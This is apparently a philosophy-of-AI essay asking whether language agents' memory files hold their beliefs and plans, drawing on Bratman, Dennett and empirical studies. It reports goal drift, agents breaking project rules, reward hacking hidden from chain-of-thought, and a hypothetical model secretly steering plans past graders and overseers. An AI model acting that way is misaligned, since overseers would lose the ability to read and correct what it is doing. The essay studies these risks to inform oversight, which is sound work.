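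There are two reasons for caution in applying this to Isabella. First, most of the false facts contradicted what the model had learned in training, whereas nothing in its training contradicts a note about her refrigerator. Second, a sensible believer gives up a claim after hearing good arguments against it, so the trained model's persistence in its claims about cakes is weak evidence that it believed them. Trained models were also sometimes inconsistent. One trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

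Slocum and colleagues also examined the model's internal states, using small classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones. On a standard version of this test, all but the most implausible implanted facts resembled true statements, whether they came from prompts or training. A stricter version, run on a smaller model, detected most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed only the more plausible ones from training, including all the false news from after the model's original training data ended. The researchers note that a detectable difference needn't mean disbelief, since stylistic quirks in the artificial documents could have caused it.

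### Belief-like states inside the model

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria to models' internal states. The title refers to attention heads, components of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Large models distinguished true statements from false ones well, and altering the relevant activations reliably changed their behavior. Coherence was only moderate, and uniformity improved when the researchers trained their measuring tools on varied subjects. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard philosophical accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism.

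This strengthens the objection that notes need a reader, because the reader now seems to have belief-like states of its own. Those states are less uniform than notes but affect the agent's actions more directly. An experimenter could leave "The refrigerator is empty" in Isabella's context and alter the model's activations so that it treated the sentence as false. If she then stayed at home instead of going shopping, her action would have followed the model's state and not the note. But a drug that blocked a person's recall could also keep them from going shopping without erasing the memory. A defender of the notes could likewise say that Isabella's belief was still in the file and the experimenter had only stopped her from using it.

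## When is a written plan an intention?

A task list is harder to interpret than a note about a refrigerator. An agent can't take "Book the hall" to be true, and the same words could be a suggestion, a reminder, an order from a user or something the agent is set on doing.

In 1990, long before language agents existed, the artificial intelligence researcher Martha Pollack argued that people use the word "plan" for two different things. One is a recipe, a set of steps that would achieve some result, which anyone can write down without intending to follow it. The other is the state of mind of someone who has a plan. Horton and Hirst (1993), in *Knowledge About Planning*, summarise Pollack's view of a plan as "a set of mental attitudes towards a structured object", where the object is the recipe.

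On Pollack's definition, a person has a plan to arrange a party by emailing a caterer and booking a hall if she

- believes that doing these things will amount to arranging the party,
- believes that she can do each of them,
- intends to do each of them, and
- intends to arrange the party by doing them.

A person can have a plan that won't work, because she may be wrong about what the steps will achieve. She can also know a recipe for doing something without planning to do it. Someone who teaches event management knows the recipes for dozens of parties but doesn't intend to hold any of them. An overseer reading an agent's task list can see the recipe, but needs to know whether the agent intends to follow it.

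### What an intention does

Some philosophers, including Robert Audi and Paul Churchland, tried to explain intending as a combination of wanting and believing. Bratman rejects this view in *Two Faces of Intention* because people often decide in advance what they will do.

In Bratman's account, an intention has four roles:

- It settles a question. Someone who intends to hold a party on Friday stops asking whether to hold one.
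- It prompts reasoning about means. Plans usually start out incomplete, so she has to work out where the party will be and who will cook.
- It rules out incompatible options. She won't seriously consider a train that leaves on Friday afternoon.
- It resists being reopened without a reason. A passing doubt shouldn't cancel the party, though a burst pipe might.

Bratman later asked when it is reasonable to keep an intention rather than reconsider it. People have little time to think, and others rely on what they have said they will do, so someone who reconsidered every decision each morning would get little done, though never reconsidering would be no better.

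### Intentions in program code

In the 1980s, programmers began to build these roles into software they called belief-desire-intention systems. According to *Planning Agents*, the first working system was PRS, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987. Bratman designed another, IRMA, with David Israel and Pollack. Anand Rao and Georgeff later gave the approach its standard formulation.

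*BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, 2024) describes the basic loop of a BDI agent. The program collects new events, updates its beliefs, selects plans and carries out a step of one it has selected, which leads to new events. It stores recipes in a plan library and the plans it has adopted in a separate structure of intentions, so the two kinds of plan that Pollack distinguishes are kept in different places in memory. The program also takes its existing intentions into account when it selects a plan, so a programmer can make it reject plans that conflict with them.

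Ichida and colleagues built a version whose beliefs and plans are English sentences. One plan, for getting a metal pot, applies if the agent is in the kitchen and sees that the cupboard is closed. Its steps are to open the cupboard and take the pot. A language model judges whether the agent's current beliefs support those conditions. If they do, the program commits to the steps and tracks any subgoals until it achieves them. If no plan fits, or a plan fails, the program falls back on behaviour it has learned by trial and error.

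A plan written in English can therefore control what an agent does. In most language agents, though, the model rather than ordinary code carries out the plan. The model reads it along with everything else in the context, and may follow the next item or ignore it. The plan may still be an intention, since people also have to interpret their plans and adapt them to the situation. But because the model can ignore the plan, we can't tell from the scaffold's code whether the agent is committed to anything.

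### When the hall isn't free

Suppose an agent has the task list "Email the caterer, then book the hall." It emails the caterer with the date and address, and then finds that someone else has already booked the hall. Its next steps would help show whether it had an intention or only a recipe.

| Role | What to expect if the agent intends to hold the party | What to expect if the list is only a recipe |
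|---|---|---|
| Settling | It doesn't ask again whether to hold a party | It weighs the party against other projects each time it reads the list |
| Means | It looks for another hall and sends the caterer the new address | It marks the second item as failed and stops |
| Ruling out | It passes over a restaurant that bans outside caterers | It books whatever venue comes up first |
| Stability | It reconsiders the hall but keeps the party | It drops the party when someone mentions a picnic |

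The message to the caterer is perhaps the best sign that the plan is an intention, because the list doesn't mention it. An agent that merely worked through the items wouldn't have sent it, and the caterer would have gone to the wrong building. Trying to book the same hall twenty times would be a bad sign, because it would show persistence without any reasoning about means. An overseer could also cancel the party and see whether the agent stopped looking for halls.

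Even if the agent did everything in the middle column, the list might not be the intention, since the email to the caterer might be enough to make the model look for a venue. An experimenter could check by deleting the list from some copies of the agent just before the hall turned out to be unavailable.

### Do agents keep to their goals?

Experimenters haven't run exactly this test, but several groups have studied whether agents keep to a goal stated in their instructions. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave them a goal, such as maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies the fund invested in. The two goals required buying different stocks. Each step represented three months of trading, and the longest runs exceeded 100,000 tokens.

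In one setting, the agents spent 30 steps receiving news and emails that argued for the other goal but never ordered a change. The researchers scored goal drift as the fall in the share of the budget that the agent spent on the right stocks. If it spent 80% on them in an undisturbed run and 60% under pressure, its drift was 0.2. They averaged the scores over 20 versions of each run.

When the instructions only stated the profit goal, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ended with drift between 0.5 and 0.6, while the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o ended with drift above 0.9. Telling the agents that profit was their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. A human fund manager might also change course after many complaints from investors, and Bratman's fourth role allows an agent to reconsider for a good reason, so the drift under the first instructions may not be a failure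 of stability, even though it looks like one.

In a second setting, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks after the switch in all 240 runs, including those with added pressure. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

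Arike and colleagues suspect that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. When the researchers replaced those actions with meaningless text, agents drifted more as the number of meaningless examples grew, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If this suspicion is right, steadiness under pressure isn't good evidence of an intention either. An agent could buy profitable stocks for 30 steps out of something like habit, and only a change of circumstances would distinguish that from an intention.

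Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiments with newer models. Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o mini kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then let the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that didn't reason before acting continued that agent's mistakes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the goal, but only GPT-5.1 did so consistently when the researchers repeated the handover in a long run with a change of goal. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents only had to order a queue of patients, most models recovered well.

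In one test, after the agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make reducing emissions the goal, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched. Past conduct apparently influenced the agents that didn't switch more than the sentence stating the goal did. They were also receiving messages that argued against the new goal, so the edit wasn't the only influence on them.

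Coding agents often get standing instructions from a file in the project. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) put a rule in such a file and gave agents 12 programming tasks in a row. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by relying on a stored login check, and code comments warned that this was unsafe. GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first, but by the ninth task was breaking it in all ten runs. It hardly ever broke the opposite rule, which favoured security, when the comments gave reasons to favour speed. The warnings gave it some reason to reconsider, but a careful employee would have raised the problem with whoever wrote the rule.

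Agents can fail in less orderly ways on longer runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of errors and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to how full the context was.

### Do agents carry out their plans?

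A plan makes more specific demands than a goal. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix bugs in software. The standard instructions told them to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduced the bug, change the code and check the result. The researchers scored compliance as the cube root of three fractions multiplied together: the share of the planned phases that the agent performed, the share it performed in the right order, and a third that falls below 1 when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that found the code, changed it and stopped would score

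(0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

Compliance with the plan varied by model. Devstral-small, a coding model, usually performed its phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini often skipped the test on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, as a sensible programmer might. Removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models, so the text had some effect.

Measuring compliance alone would have exaggerated the plan's effect, because agents without a plan still followed much of the same routine, presumably from training. When the plan was changed to put the test after the code change, Devstral-small still wrote the test first. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success rates and made DeepSeek-V3 follow the plan more closely. A person who needed such frequent reminders would seem only weakly committed to the plan, though people do use checklists to keep to their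 plans.

Those plans came from the developers. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had agents write their own plans, gave each plan back to the model as text, and checked whether the agent carried out all the steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. Across three models, agents kept to the plan in 22% to 27% of runs on simulated household tasks, 12% to 25% on software bugs, 28% to 45% on one set of web tasks, and 42% to 68% on another.

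This is a strict standard, especially for long plans. If an agent had an 80% chance of carrying out each step properly, it would complete a five-step plan 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time, and a seven-step plan 21% of the time. DeepSeek-V4 came close to this pattern on household tasks, completing 37% of plans with four or five steps and 21% of those with six or seven. The other two models' completion rates dropped faster as plans got longer. The checking was also unreliable, since the program that did it agreed only modestly with human judges, who agreed no better with each other.

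Oota and colleagues also built scaffolds that enforced the plan in code, much as a belief-desire-intention program does. With DeepSeek-V4, the agent succeeded at 44% of household tasks without a plan, 48% with a plan as text, and 56% when code made it follow a fixed plan. Success rose to 63% when the scaffold revised the rest of the plan after each step, and to 84% when it broke the task into subgoals. Trying several plans and choosing the best result raised success to 92%, but used more attempts. Enforcing a fixed plan therefore helped less than the other scaffolds did. One would expect this on Bratman's account, on which an agent must keep working out means, not just follow steps.

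The agents in *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) came closer to that. They spent hours building computer games while their scaffolds compressed the context several times. A language model judged whether each sampled operation served the assigned task and whether it followed the agent's initial plan. On the largest games, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both measures throughout. GPT-6.1 Sol also kept to the task throughout, but only 91.4% of its operations followed the plan in the last quarter of a run. Nearly all the others still served the goal, and were typically outside the plan because someone had approved additions after the agent wrote it. An intention should work this way, with the agent keeping its goal while changing how it pursues it. Because the reviewer judged only sampled operations, these figures aren't comparable with a test of whether agents complete every step in order.

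### Acceptance, opinions and premises

If an agent acts on a sentence in one setting and ignores it in another, its attitude may be closer to acceptance than to belief. In 1992 L. Jonathan Cohen defined believing something as a disposition to feel that it is true, and accepting it as a policy of using it as a premise. People can decide what to use as a premise even though they can't choose what feels true to them. On his definitions, an agent that felt nothing would have no beliefs but might still accept things.

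Bratman, also writing in 1992, added that acceptance depends on context. Someone planning building work may assume, to be safe, that the cost will be at the top of the builder's estimate. If a friend offered a bet on the final cost, the same person would guess lower. The person's belief about the cost is the same in both cases, but the sensible assumption depends on its purpose.

Dennett's "opinions", or bets on the truth of particular sentences, are similar. In *How to Change Your Mind* (1978), he contrasts them with beliefs, which change constantly without anyone making up their mind. Only language users can have opinions, and their behaviour may not match them. A nervous passenger can conclude that flying is safe and still grip the armrest. In Dennett's terms, the agent that says the storeroom is locked but treats it as open has the opinion that the door is locked and the belief that it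 is open.

Keith Frankish combined these ideas in *Mind and Supermind* (2004), which describes a mind with two levels. The basic level consists of non-conscious beliefs and desires that come in degrees and show in behaviour, much as an interpretationist would say. At the second level, a person consciously adopts a policy of using a sentence as a premise in her reasoning. She keeps to this policy because, at the basic level, she believes that she has adopted the premise and she wants to stand by it. The whole person adopts the premise, so the resulting state belongs to her, at the personal level, rather than to a part of her brain.

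This theory can accept the objection that stored sentences need a reader, because it treats them as premises, and a premise has no effect on someone's reasoning until she takes it up. The theory also fits the facts that a sentence is either in the file or not and that models often give up claims from a prompt when challenged. Private notes in Hangman also serve as premises, since the agent picks a word and then answers as if it were fixed.

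But Frankish's theory requires basic beliefs and desires beneath the stored sentences. If the theory applies to language agents, the stored sentences can't be all the beliefs they have, because something has to explain why the agent treats those sentences as premises. An interpretationist could argue that the agent has these basic beliefs and desires by pointing to behaviour that makes sense only if the agent takes itself to be working from its notes and tries to keep to them. Someone who denies that the agent has any basic beliefs can't use the theory to show that the sentences in its file are beliefs.

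Acceptance also suits some sentences better than others. It fits "Book the hall", because an agent can adopt a plan as settled even when the plan contains nothing to believe. It also fits a coding rule, as long as the agent keeps applying it. But when Isabella sees an empty refrigerator, the scaffold stores the observation without her deciding to reason from it, and the note is supposed to match the evidence. Belief remains the closer comparison for such notes.

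An overseer would learn less from the sentences an agent accepts than from its beliefs. A lawyer who accepts her client's innocence in court may still not trust him outside it. Similarly, a task list could be a good guide to how an agent will organise a party without showing what it would do afterwards, or whether its model was pursuing some other goal all along.

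## Is the model a part of the agent, as neurons are part of a person?

Nobody can follow in detail what a language model computes between reading a task list and writing the next action. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept this, but they think it matters less than it seems to, because nobody can follow what a person's neurons do either, and people still understand one another well enough to organise a party. They draw on Daniel Dennett's distinction between the personal and the subpersonal, introduced in *Content and Consciousness* (1969).

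### Pain and the nervous system

Suppose someone touches a hot stove and pulls her hand away because it hurts. Hornsby (2000) explains in *Personal and Sub-Personal* that, for Dennett, once we have said that she is in pain, that she knows where it hurts and that this made her react, there is nothing more to say about her as a person. We could go on to describe her nerves and brain, but he thought we would then no longer be talking about pain. Dennett called the first level of explanation personal and the second sub-personal.

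Philosophers have since understood the distinction in several ways. Drayson, in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, thinks Dennett was defending a new kind of psychology. In the 1960s, psychologists had begun to explain abilities such as seeing depth by dividing them into simpler ones, such as telling inputs apart, and attributing each simpler ability to a subsystem of the person. They still used psychological words for these subsystems, so for Drayson both levels belong to psychology, and they differ in whether an explanation is about the whole person or the parts.

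For philosophers of the Pittsburgh school, who were influenced by Wilfrid Sellars, a personal explanation belongs to what Sellars called the "space of reasons". It shows that an action made sense given what the person believed and wanted. A subpersonal explanation, on this view, describes causes and natural laws and isn't psychological at all. Hornsby, who defends a view of this kind, objects that the distinction between wholes and parts isn't enough to separate the two kinds of explanation. A mass of gas is a whole and its molecules are parts, yet nobody explains what either does by giving its reasons.

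Some writers also use "subpersonal" for states like the stored grammar rules that Stich distinguished from beliefs. Drayson points out that the philosopher José Bermúdez switches between this sense and a broader one in consecutive sentences, which makes his argument against Fodor's theory invalid.

Whether Isabella's notes fall on the same side of the distinction as her model depends on what the distinction means. If it is between whole and parts, they do, because the memory file is a part of the agent too. The claim that Isabella believes the refrigerator is empty is about the whole agent, while the claim that her file contains "The refrigerator is empty" is about one of its parts. Equating the two requires something like the further claim Fodor and William Lycan make about people, that each of a person's beliefs corresponds to a state of some part of that person. The sentence is easy to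 read, but so is a car's fuel gauge, which is still only a part of the car. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) recommends applying the distinction primarily to statements, which would at least stop anyone from treating legibility as a sign that a sentence is at the personal level.

If the distinction is between reasons and causes, the notes seem more personal than the model does. An empty refrigerator is a reason to go shopping, and a multiplication in a neural network isn't. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini probably have something like this in mind, since they also write about the space of reasons. But the model's output often includes an argument for an action, which people can assess as good or bad reasoning, so it isn't obvious that the model contributes only causes.

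### The analogy as an argument

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that language agents resemble humans in two respects. Both have beliefs, desires and plans that people can interpret, and both have subpersonal processes that people can't. They concede that language agents may do little for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside neural networks. Their hope is that we can do without it. Their argument seems to be this:

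1. People's plans are intelligible to others, although their neurons are not.
2. A language agent's model is related to its stored beliefs and plans as a person's neurons are related to that person's beliefs and plans.
3. So a language agent's plans are intelligible, although its model is not.

The first step is true, but people don't discover each other's plans by inspecting where the brain stores them. They ask, watch what others do, and draw on long experience of other people. This suggests that we could get to know an agent in the same way, without access to its memory. Reading the file is more like reading someone's diary, which helps only if the owner is honest in it and acts on what they wrote.

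The second step has a more basic problem. A person's belief that the refrigerator is empty is presumably a state of that person's neurons. Isabella's note is in a file separate from her model, and a programmer could copy it into another agent that runs on a different model. So the note and the model are two parts that work together, unlike a belief and the neurons behind it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also compare the model to the agent's cerebral cortex, because it does most of the cognitive processing. This comparison is better than the one with neurons, since a cortex is a part of a person, far more capable than a neuron, and just as hard to interpret. But a cortex also holds much of what the person knows. One reader of the version they posted online in 2023 commented that human planners can use beliefs and desires encoded in their neural connections as well as those they have put into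 words, while language agents would have only the textual versions. The reader wondered how much of what people believe and want can be captured in text. This slightly overstates the difference, since a model's weights hold plenty of information that nobody wrote in the file, such as that Adam Smith was an economist. If the weights correspond to what a person knows without writing it down, then the file corresponds to what the person has written down, and the analogy no longer supports the view that the agent's beliefs are in the file.

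Even if the second step is close enough to the truth, the analogy isn't enough to establish the conclusion. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that a neuron-for-neuron copy of a human brain would be explainable because humans are. This inference is good because the copy would have everything that makes humans explainable, including whatever it is about neurons that makes people usually act on their beliefs. A language agent has only the outline of a human mind, in which observations lead to beliefs, and beliefs and desires lead to plans. Whether the agent acts on the sentences in its memory depends on its model, and the experiments with altered notes show that no one can assume a model will act on whatever sentences it reads.

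Dennett's remarks about reasons suggest the same gap. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* (2026) argues, against Drayson, that Dennett's 1969 book contains more than one view of how the personal and subpersonal levels are related. Dennett treated pain as belonging only to the personal level, but he also held that a reason is someone's real reason for an action only if an event with that reason's content is among the information-processing events that cause the action. If he is right about reasons, whether Isabella went shopping because the refrigerator was empty depends partly on her subpersonal processes. Retrieving the sentence is an event with the right content, but whether it helped cause her trip depends on what the model did with the sentence.

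### A part that can read

A neuron receives signals from other neurons and sends signals on, but it can't read English, draw a conclusion or answer a question. A language model does all three, or at least something that looks very like them.

Some followers of Wittgenstein would say that only the agent can read, and that saying the model reads commits the mereological fallacy, the mistake of applying to a part a word that is true only of the whole. According to *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction* (Drayson, 2012), Dennett answers that there is no fallacy if the part behaves enough like a person to justify the word. A language model meets that condition more easily than any part of a brain does, since people can converse with a model that has no memory file.

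But the reasons for saying that a model reads may also be reasons for saying that it believes things, and Mendozza and Søgaard's experiments suggest that models have belief-like states of their own. Those states could conflict with the file, whereas a neuron has no beliefs that could conflict with the person's.

Drayson also describes a second traditional objection, the homunculus fallacy, which is another name for the problem of the little reader in the head. In 1961, the psychologist Fred Attneave realised that positing little people avoids this problem as long as each is less capable than the person they make up. Investigators can then divide each one into simpler ones, until they reach components they can describe without psychological words.

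Language agents break this rule at the first step. Isabella can plan her day because her model can write a plan for a day, and the scaffold's contribution is simple by comparison. The network consists of simple arithmetic, so the regress ends there. But explaining how Isabella plans requires looking inside the model. The way the model and the file work together explains other things, such as how she can mention an invitation she gave the day before.

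Removing the model also does far more damage than removing the notes. The model can still reason and talk without the notes, though it won't know about the party, but removing the model leaves only a text file and some code that can do nothing useful with it. This inequality is roughly what one would expect if the model were the agent's cortex and the file its memory, so it doesn't prove that the model is the real agent and the notes are an accessory. Removing all of a person's neurons would also leave nothing that thinks, while severe amnesia can leave a person able to reason.

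Something sophisticated can also be part of a larger whole. A company is made up of people who can reason and pursue their own interests. Suppose the minutes of its board meetings record a plan to open a shop in Leeds by June. Someone who has read the minutes can predict much of what the company will do without meeting anyone who works there. If the finance director secretly wants the shop to fail, the minutes become a poor guide, but the director is still just as much a part of the company. A defender of the neuron analogy can therefore insist that the model is part of the agent, but needs a separate argument that the model acts as the stored plans describe.

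### Talking to oneself

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner gives a different reason for regarding the model as a part of the agent. He thinks a pure language model, one trained only to predict text, is a poor candidate for an agent. It has no memories of its own life, no senses that give it a single point of view, no lasting goals and no emotional reactions. He calls it an "agent smoothie" because it has learned from millions of documents by people who disagreed with each other. A chatbot may reply angrily to an insult, but the anger disappears if someone deletes the insult from the conversation. Buckner says this description fits GPT-3 better than its successors, which developers have made more consistent through hidden instructions and other changes.

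Buckner suggests that a language model could guide and connect the other components of an artificial mind, much as inner speech does in people. Young children often talk to themselves, and the psychologist Jean Piaget saw this as an immature habit that they outgrow. Lev Vygotsky thought that it helps them solve problems and gradually becomes silent. For example, a child learning to tie a shoelace may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears, which helps the child remember the order of the steps and keep at it until the knot is done.

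One of Buckner's examples is Inner Monologue, a robot system from Google. In a simulated test, three bowls each held a block of the matching colour, and a person told the system to put the blocks into mismatching bowls. One component described the scene in English. The language model then wrote the goal (yellow block in blue bowl, red in yellow, blue in red) and the first action. Another component reported in words whether the action had succeeded, and the cycle repeated until all the blocks were in place. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift and hinted at the reason, the model proposed finding a lighter one. Buckner reports that the system outperformed other leading systems on a variety of tasks, so having the parts of a program exchange messages in English achieved more here than McDermott might have expected.

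The model is plainly only a part of that robot, which depends on other components to recognise and move objects. It isn't clear that the same is true of Isabella, whose model makes nearly all her decisions. Her model seems more like a cortex than an inner voice.

Buckner's proposal also gives less support than it first appears to the idea that an agent's notes are beliefs. If a model produces something like inner speech, a stored sentence is like a remembered piece of inner speech. Some inner speech expresses beliefs, but much of it doesn't. The child with the shoelace, for example, doesn't believe there is a rabbit. People also differ greatly in how much inner speech they have, and some report almost none. In a study that Buckner cites, people with less inner speech did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but not noticeably worse at switching between tasks. They presumably have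 as many beliefs as anyone else. So even if stored sentences are beliefs, their resemblance to inner speech isn't the reason.

### GPT-10 plans a party

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do consider the possibility that the model works against the agent. They imagine a language agent built on an advanced future model, GPT-10, which has unexpectedly developed goals of its own. When the scaffold prompts it for a plan to organise a Valentine's Day party, GPT-10 writes one that secretly promotes those goals instead. In 2023 they gave three reasons for thinking this less worrying than it sounds:

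- Nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, and it has no information about how the agent works. It therefore has no incentive to mislead and no idea which answers would steer the agent in which direction.
- The model's weights don't change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term scheme only by storing information in the agent's memory.
- Anything that it stored there would be in plain view.

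The first reason depends on GPT-10 having some idea of what becomes of its text, as an objection to Descartes that Hornsby discusses helps to show. Descartes thought that the soul moves the body through the pineal gland, in the middle of the brain. But a rational being can deliberately use one thing to move another only if it knows how the first affects the second, and nobody knows how a gland has to move to raise a hand. If GPT-10 had no idea what became of its text, it likewise couldn't deliberately use the text to move anything else.

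Even in 2023, some models had more information than this. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft, among their examples of language agents. According to Buckner, Voyager has GPT-4 turn plans into program code for tasks such as mining coal. The model receives the agent's inventory and location as text, along with feedback on errors, and checks whether the agent's actions succeeded. This gives the model a good deal of evidence that something is running the code.

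By 2025 this part of the reply had become hard to defend. Claudius, Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, had tools for keeping notes and sending emails. A model can hardly use such tools without a description of what they do, and that description in effect tells it that its outputs drive an agent with a memory. Developers now also train models on long tasks in which the model chooses actions, sees the results and decides what to write down for later. Such a model may still lack important information, such as who reads its notes or what other software checks its actions. It may also know about its memory but fail to use it well, as Qwen3 32B's poor results with optional note-taking in Hangman showed.

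None of this gives a model goals of its own. But any such goals were supposed to be harmless because the model had so little information, and in many current agents it has too much for that assumption to hold.

The second reason was never quite right, because fixed weights can carry a policy from one occasion to the next, as with a Hangman host that always picks "jazz". GPT-10 could likewise recommend a particular florist whenever anyone needed flowers, whether in Isabella's town or through any other agent that used the same model. Isabella's records would show where she bought her flowers, but they needn't contain a plan to favour that florist. GPT-10 would need to store something only if its scheme depended on facts it learned along the way, such as which guests had a key to the pharmacy.

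A note about the key would be in plain view, as the third reason requires. But Isabella's file would contain sentences like "Klaus has a key to the pharmacy" anyway, so an overseer could read and understand the note and have no reason to connect it with a scheme.

In addition to these three reasons, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a less advanced model, such as GPT-4, could grade each plan for effectiveness and danger, and that the scaffold could block any plan that failed. They also hope that better methods of examining a model's inner states will make deception harder. They recommend improving agents with longer memories and better tools rather than more powerful models. Developers have done both, and current agents run on far more capable models than Isabella did. The grading would probably stop a plan to poison the guests, but it would be less likely to stop a plan that named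 one florist rather than another, since nothing is wrong with the plan as written.

Their comparison with other kinds of AI is more convincing. They contrast language agents with Gato, a system that learned to play games and perform other tasks without anything like reasoning from beliefs and desires. They think advanced descendants of Gato, moving objects in the world without stating any plan in words, would be much less safe than language agents. An overseer is better off with a plan to check against the agent's actions than with the actions alone, even if the plan may sometimes mislead.

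An overseer could also change the model and leave the notes alone, much as Menon and colleagues did when they had different models take over from an agent that had drifted from its goal. The overseer could run several copies of Isabella with the same memory file and different models. If only the copy that runs on GPT-10 keeps choosing the same expensive florist, that preference probably comes from the model. The test would miss a preference that all the models shared, and models trained on much the same text could well share one.

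## What does the model's processing add that the sentences do not show?

A model would rarely add a taste for one expensive florist to Isabella's behaviour. But any model does a lot of processing between reading a note and choosing an action. Much of this processing makes no difference to claim (c), that reading the stored sentences is enough to know what the agent believes and plans, but some of it does.

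### Between the note and the shopping trip

Suppose Isabella's file contains notes that she is planning a party, that her guests love live music and that the cafe is short of money. She buys paper streamers. To get from these notes to the purchase, the model has to understand the words, as an overseer would too. This does not affect (c) unless the model interprets the words differently from the overseer.

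The model also draws on knowledge from training. An overseer usually knows the same things, but a model may know more. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a protein's raw sequence and found signs inside the model that it had recognised the protein's function. If an agent's file contained that sequence, most people would see only a string of letters, so claim (c) would be false for them, though perhaps true for a biochemist.

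In Smallville the model also influences which notes it will see later, because it rates the importance of each memory. Agents with search tools can choose what to look up. An overseer who reads the whole memory file can't tell which sentences the agent will retrieve later. A fairly simple remedy is for the scaffold to save a copy of every context for the overseer to read.

How an agent weighs considerations is harder to see. Isabella's notes mention both the music and the money but don't record how much each matters to her. She bought streamers and hired no band because of how the model balanced the two. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest asking GPT-4 to list the pros and cons of a plan. They expect the list to correlate reliably with the changes GPT-4 would make to the plan in other circumstances. They report no test of this, but it would be easy to get the list, offer Isabella a free band,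 and see whether the plan changes as the list implies. Without such evidence, an overseer who has read "buy streamers" knows the current plan but not what would replace it if the cafe had more money.

An aim that appears in no note would count most directly against (c), because the overseer would miss something that guides what the agent does.

### Does written reasoning show what the model weighed?

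Most current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If the chain of thought were accurate and complete, it would show the overseer how the model weighed the music against the money.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a bias added to the prompt. In some prompts, the user said they thought a particular answer was right. In others, the correct answer to every example question was (A). The models often switched to the answer the bias favoured and argued for it without mentioning the bias. Over 13 sets of tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

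Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that nobody would give biased prompts to the model in a language agent. They also tried similar prompts on GPT-4, which didn't produce the wrong answers or faulty reasoning.

Neither reply is very strong. An agent's context is full of other people's opinions, since users make suggestions and Isabella's neighbours tell her whom to vote for. If the bias didn't change GPT-4's answers, there was no hidden influence for its reasoning to leave out. Their attempt is some evidence that GPT-4 was resistant to this kind of bias, but it can't show whether its reasoning would have mentioned an influence that did change its answers.

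In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested newer models trained to reason at length. Each model answered each question twice, once without a hint and once with one. The six kinds of hint included a user's suggestion, a visual pattern in the example questions and an answer left in the question's metadata. The researchers looked only at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left the hint out was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

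In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a scoring flaw rewarded certain wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of their reasoning. This resembles the case of the florist, because training had put a policy into the weights and the text gave almost no sign of it.

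The low rates partly reflect the kind of task. A model doesn't need to write anything down to use a hinted answer, but it does need to write down some intermediate results when a problem is too long to solve in one step. An overseer can read those results, although the text could still omit why the model chose one approach over another.

### Explaining a choice and guiding the next one

All these experiments concern reasoning that a model writes for a single answer. An agent rereads the sentences stored in its memory, so a note that is wrong about how the agent reached a decision can still be a good guide to what the agent does later.

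Suppose the model picks Thursday for a tasting because Thursday came first in a list, but writes in Isabella's file, "I chose Thursday because Klaus is free then." This explanation is false. But if Klaus later says he is busy on Thursday, the model reads the note and may well move the tasting. In that case, the stated reason affects the plan even though it played no part in the original choice. People, too, sometimes make up a justification and then feel bound by it.

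The real cause remains, though, so the next time the model has to pick a day, it may again take whichever is listed first, and the file will contain another sensible reason. An overseer could use the notes to predict what Isabella will do if Klaus cancels, but not to explain why her events keep falling on the first day listed. That habit isn't visible in any single note, though it might show up in a comparison of many decisions.

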